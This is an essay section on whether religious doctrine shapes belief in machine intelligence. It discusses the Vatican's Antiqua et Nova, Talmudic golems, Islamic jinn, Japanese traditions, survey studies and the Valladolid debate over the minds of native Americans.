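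### What the Vatican teaches

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from its offices for doctrine and for culture, is the fullest official Catholic statement on machine intelligence. It accepts that AI can produce text and images with a speed and skill that often match or surpass people's, and can find solutions its programmers did not foresee. However, it says AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

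The Vatican reaches this conclusion by distinguishing two meanings of "intelligence". In AI research the word describes a function, so a system is intelligent if it gives suitable responses, however it produces them. The note cites Turing's test as the model of this approach and calls it reductive. Applied to humans, the word means a faculty of the whole person. The note follows the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas in dividing this faculty into *ratio*, which is reasoning step by step, and *intellectus*, which is grasping a truth directly. A student uses *ratio* when she checks each line of a proof, and *intellectus* when she suddenly sees why the theorem has to be true.

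The argument in the Vatican's note depends less on the soul, and more on the body, than one might expect. According to the note, body and soul form a single nature, and the human spirit doesn't normally know anything without the body. People learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. AI has no body and learns from data, some of which records human experiences. Turing's point that God could give a computer a soul therefore doesn't answer most of the Vatican's case, since that soul would still lack a human life to learn from.

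This is a good account of how human and machine intelligence differ, but it doesn't show that a machine can't think. A being might think without a body, and Aquinas believed that angels do. The note also describes present systems as mostly "narrow", built for particular jobs such as translating or forecasting storms. That was already a doubtful description of language models in early 2025 and is a poor one now. The note leaves room for change when it says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, but not when it says that no AI application can genuinely feel empathy.

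According to the note, the capacity to understand belongs to human nature, whether a person exercises it well or badly. An unconscious patient therefore has intelligence in the Vatican's sense, while no machine could gain it through performance, even by proving the Riemann hypothesis. The Vatican can agree with Chen and colleagues about everything a language model does and still give the opposite answer on whether it is intelligent, much as the accountant and Haikonen would.

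Part of the case in the Vatican's note is that treating human intelligence and AI as too alike may lead us to value people by the work they can do, and so to think less of those who are old, ill or not yet born. This is a serious worry, and Kim and McGill's experiments give it some support. It is a reason to be careful with the word "intelligence", but like Jefferson's fear for religion and social order, it has no bearing on whether a machine thinks.

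The Church has since given the subject more prominence. In May 2025 the new pope told the cardinals that he had chosen the name Leo XIV partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and he said AI was bringing another. A year later he issued an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers (*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

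### Golems, jinn and old tools

The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, has a story about an artificial man who fails a test of speech. The sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to him, gets no answer, concludes that one of his colleagues made the man and tells him to return to his dust. Descartes proposed speech as the way to tell a machine from a human being more than a thousand years later. Jewish tradition also links speech to the soul. Where Genesis has Adam become "a living soul", the ancient Aramaic translation by Onkelos has "a speaking spirit".

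In the early eighteenth century Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi considered whether such a being, by then known as a golem, could count towards the ten men required for communal prayer. He decided that it couldn't, partly because Zeira would not have destroyed a man who could be counted. Ashkenazi was asking who belongs to a community with religious duties, which can be answered without deciding how intelligent the golem is. We can't tell from the story what Zeira should have done if the man had replied. A Jew who believes that speech shows the presence of a soul has some reason to take a talking machine seriously, though she may also think that speech stopped being a good sign once people learned to make machines imitate it.

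Turing brought Islam into his argument by asking how Christians regard the "Moslem view that women have no souls". Islam has no such teaching, and in the Quran God promises believing men and women the same reward. The Quran also describes the jinn, creatures God made from fire, who can reason, choose and believe. In one chapter, a group of them hear the Quran and accept it. A Muslim therefore doesn't have to think that humans are the only intelligent creatures. According to the Quran, the spirit is God's affair, and people have received little knowledge of it. This might make a Muslim doubt an engineer who claimed to have produced a spirit, but it is equally a reason not to be too sure where God has placed one.

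Writers on robots often contrast these religions with Japanese ones. In Shinto, *kami*, or spirits, may inhabit objects as well as mountains and trees, and in medieval stories, tools come to life after a hundred years. The roboticist Masahiro Mori argued in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974) that robots have the buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. More recently, a Buddhist temple near Tokyo has held funerals for Sony's robot dogs. Many people have concluded from such examples that the Japanese accept thinking machines more easily than Westerners do.

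Surveys give this contrast little support. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues reported in 2007 that Japanese respondents had more negative attitudes towards robots than Americans did. Two years later, Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university and found that both groups associated pleasant things more with people than with robots. These studies are old and were about robots, not language models, but they give reason to be cautious about inferring people's opinions from their country's religious traditions.

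The traditions may not be about intelligence. Japanese temples and shrines also hold services for broken sewing needles, which the people attending don't consider intelligent. A person can feel gratitude towards an object, or sense a spirit in it, without believing that it can solve problems.

### Whether believers see less mind in machines

Doctrine can't show what ordinary believers think of a machine's mind, and the surveys that follow don't measure this either. *God or the Machine?* examined how religiosity relates to anxiety about AI among 1,021 Chileans, and to seeing AI as a threat among 411 religious Americans. But people can be anxious about AI without having a low opinion of its mind, as the frightened writers of the 1960s showed. And because everyone in the American sample was religious, researchers can use it to compare more devout people with less devout ones, but not believers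 with unbelievers.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) studies how religiosity relates to asking AI for moral advice. It notes that millions of people already use chatbots that companies present as spiritual guides or even gods, and that some users confess their failings to them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive her brother may be treating it as competent in a matter the Vatican reserves for people, or she may only want to put her thoughts in order.

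Caviola lists religion, along with expert opinion, culture and the media, among the factors that may shape belief in AI sentience, but gives no figures for religion's effect. The evidence here is therefore too thin to show whether religious people attribute less intelligence to AI.

Simply comparing believers with nonbelievers could mislead. Religious Americans are more likely than others to be Republicans, and in YouGov's poll Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate AI above most of the public figures. Believers might therefore seem readier to credit AI with intelligence because of their politics rather than their religion. A useful study would compare believers and nonbelievers of similar age, education, politics and experience with AI, and would ask about intelligence, consciousness and the soul separately. De Freitas and colleagues combined ratings of a robot's soul and its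 consciousness into one score, so a believer who thought the robot conscious but soulless would lower the score for purely doctrinal reasons.

One set of experiments suggests religion might make people more open to machines. In 2023 Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright reported that people reminded of God became more willing to consider AI recommendations, apparently because they felt small and were more aware that humans make mistakes. This explanation is the reverse of Turing's, since here thinking about God reduces human pride. But taking a machine's advice about a film or an investment is only weak evidence of thinking it intelligent, and small effects of reminders like this need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

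### *Sublimis Deus* and Valladolid

Religious doctrine has also made people recognise minds that they had an interest in denying. In the early sixteenth century, Spanish colonists in the Americas lived on the forced labour of the native peoples, and some claimed that these peoples were too brutish to become Christians. Missionaries disagreed. Julián Garcés, bishop of Tlaxcala in Mexico, wrote to Pope Paul III praising the native children's abilities, and the friar Bernardino de Minaya travelled to Rome to argue the native peoples' case.

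In June 1537 Pope Paul III responded with the bull *Sublimis Deus*. It declared that the Indians were "truly men", that they could understand the faith and that nobody should enslave them or take their property, even if they were not Christians. Paul reasoned that God created people for eternal life, which they can reach only through faith, so every human being must have the faculties that faith requires. He added that Christ had told his disciples to teach all nations, without exception.

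Paul also said that people believed otherwise because the devil had stirred up greedy men to claim that the Indians were brutes made to serve them. If we set aside the devil's role, this is an early account of motivated denial.

The bull had less effect than its language suggests, and forced labour continued. The emperor Charles V, who ruled Spain, objected to Rome's interference, and in 1538 the pope withdrew a companion letter that threatened enslavers with excommunication.

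In 1550 Charles summoned theologians and lawyers to Valladolid to consider whether Spain could justly make war on the Indians before preaching to them. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar who had translated Aristotle and had never been to America, argued that it could. He called the Indians barbarians whom Aristotle would have regarded as natural slaves, and said that conquest would end human sacrifice and make conversion easier. He appealed to Christ's parable of the banquet, in which the host orders his servant to compel people to come in.

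Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and former bishop of Chiapas, replied that the Indians had cities, laws and arts, and that faith must come through persuasion. He had once lived on Indian labour. In 1514, while preparing a sermon, he read a biblical passage condemning offerings bought with what belongs to the poor, and gave up the Indians he held. His religion led him to act against his own interest. Yet he also proposed bringing African slaves to the colonies to spare the Indians, and only later regretted it.

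No one has found a collective verdict by the judges at Valladolid. Both speakers argued from Christian premises, and even Sepúlveda couldn't deny that the Indians had reason, because he planned to convert them. Christianity required both men to grant the Indians some intelligence, but left them free to disagree about how much, and about what the Spanish were entitled to do to them.

The argument of *Sublimis Deus* doesn't extend to machines. Paul inferred that the Indians could understand from the fact that they were human, and nobody thinks that a language model is human. *Antiqua et Nova* uses much the same principle, that understanding belongs to human nature, to deny that AI can think.

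### Faith and the wish to be superior

Turing suspected that the theological objection is popular because people want to be superior. Religion offers some support for that wish, and *Antiqua et Nova* itself describes a kind of knowledge that sets humans apart from the animal world. But people who believe in God already accept that humans are not the most intelligent beings, and Aquinas taught that angels grasp at once what we have to work out step by step. The Vatican also teaches that human worth doesn't depend on skill or achievement. A clever machine threatens an unbelieving mathematician who bases her worth on proving theorems more than a devout one who doesn't.

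In Jewish and Christian tradition, people usually accuse the builders of pride. LaChat, in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, written in 1986 at a Methodist seminary, observes that this tradition treats trying to be God as the greatest sin, and so tends to condemn anyone who makes an artificial person. People can make this accusation, like the charge of irreverence that Turing described in 1948, while accepting that the attempt might succeed. LaChat himself thought an artificial person possible in principle, and pointed out that theologians tend to define a person by the giving and receiving of "the Word", a standard that favours a machine able to hold a real conversation.

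LaChat also recalls a course on minds and machines that he helped to teach at St John's University in Minnesota. Most students at first flatly rejected the possibility of AI. Debate revealed that they did so because they believed people have souls, or some almost magical substance that nobody could copy. As the course went on, they moved to a milder doubt, that the task was too complicated for anyone ever to finish. A few months of argument would probably not have shifted a settled doctrine. Perhaps, as Turing suspected, the students cited the soul as a respectable reason for a feeling they already had. They may also just have been thinking about the question for the first time, and the account is one teacher's memory of his classes.

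Some secular people also refuse to regard AI systems as intelligent. Searle, Block and Maudlin made their cases without mentioning God, and a person who has never believed in souls can be just as sure that only a living brain can think. Religious belief is therefore not necessary for refusing, nor is it sufficient, since some Christians defend the possibility of thinking machines. But doctrine can change which evidence matters. A Catholic who accepts *Antiqua et Nova* has no reason to reconsider when machines stop making foolish mistakes, because she never denied that they could perform the tasks.
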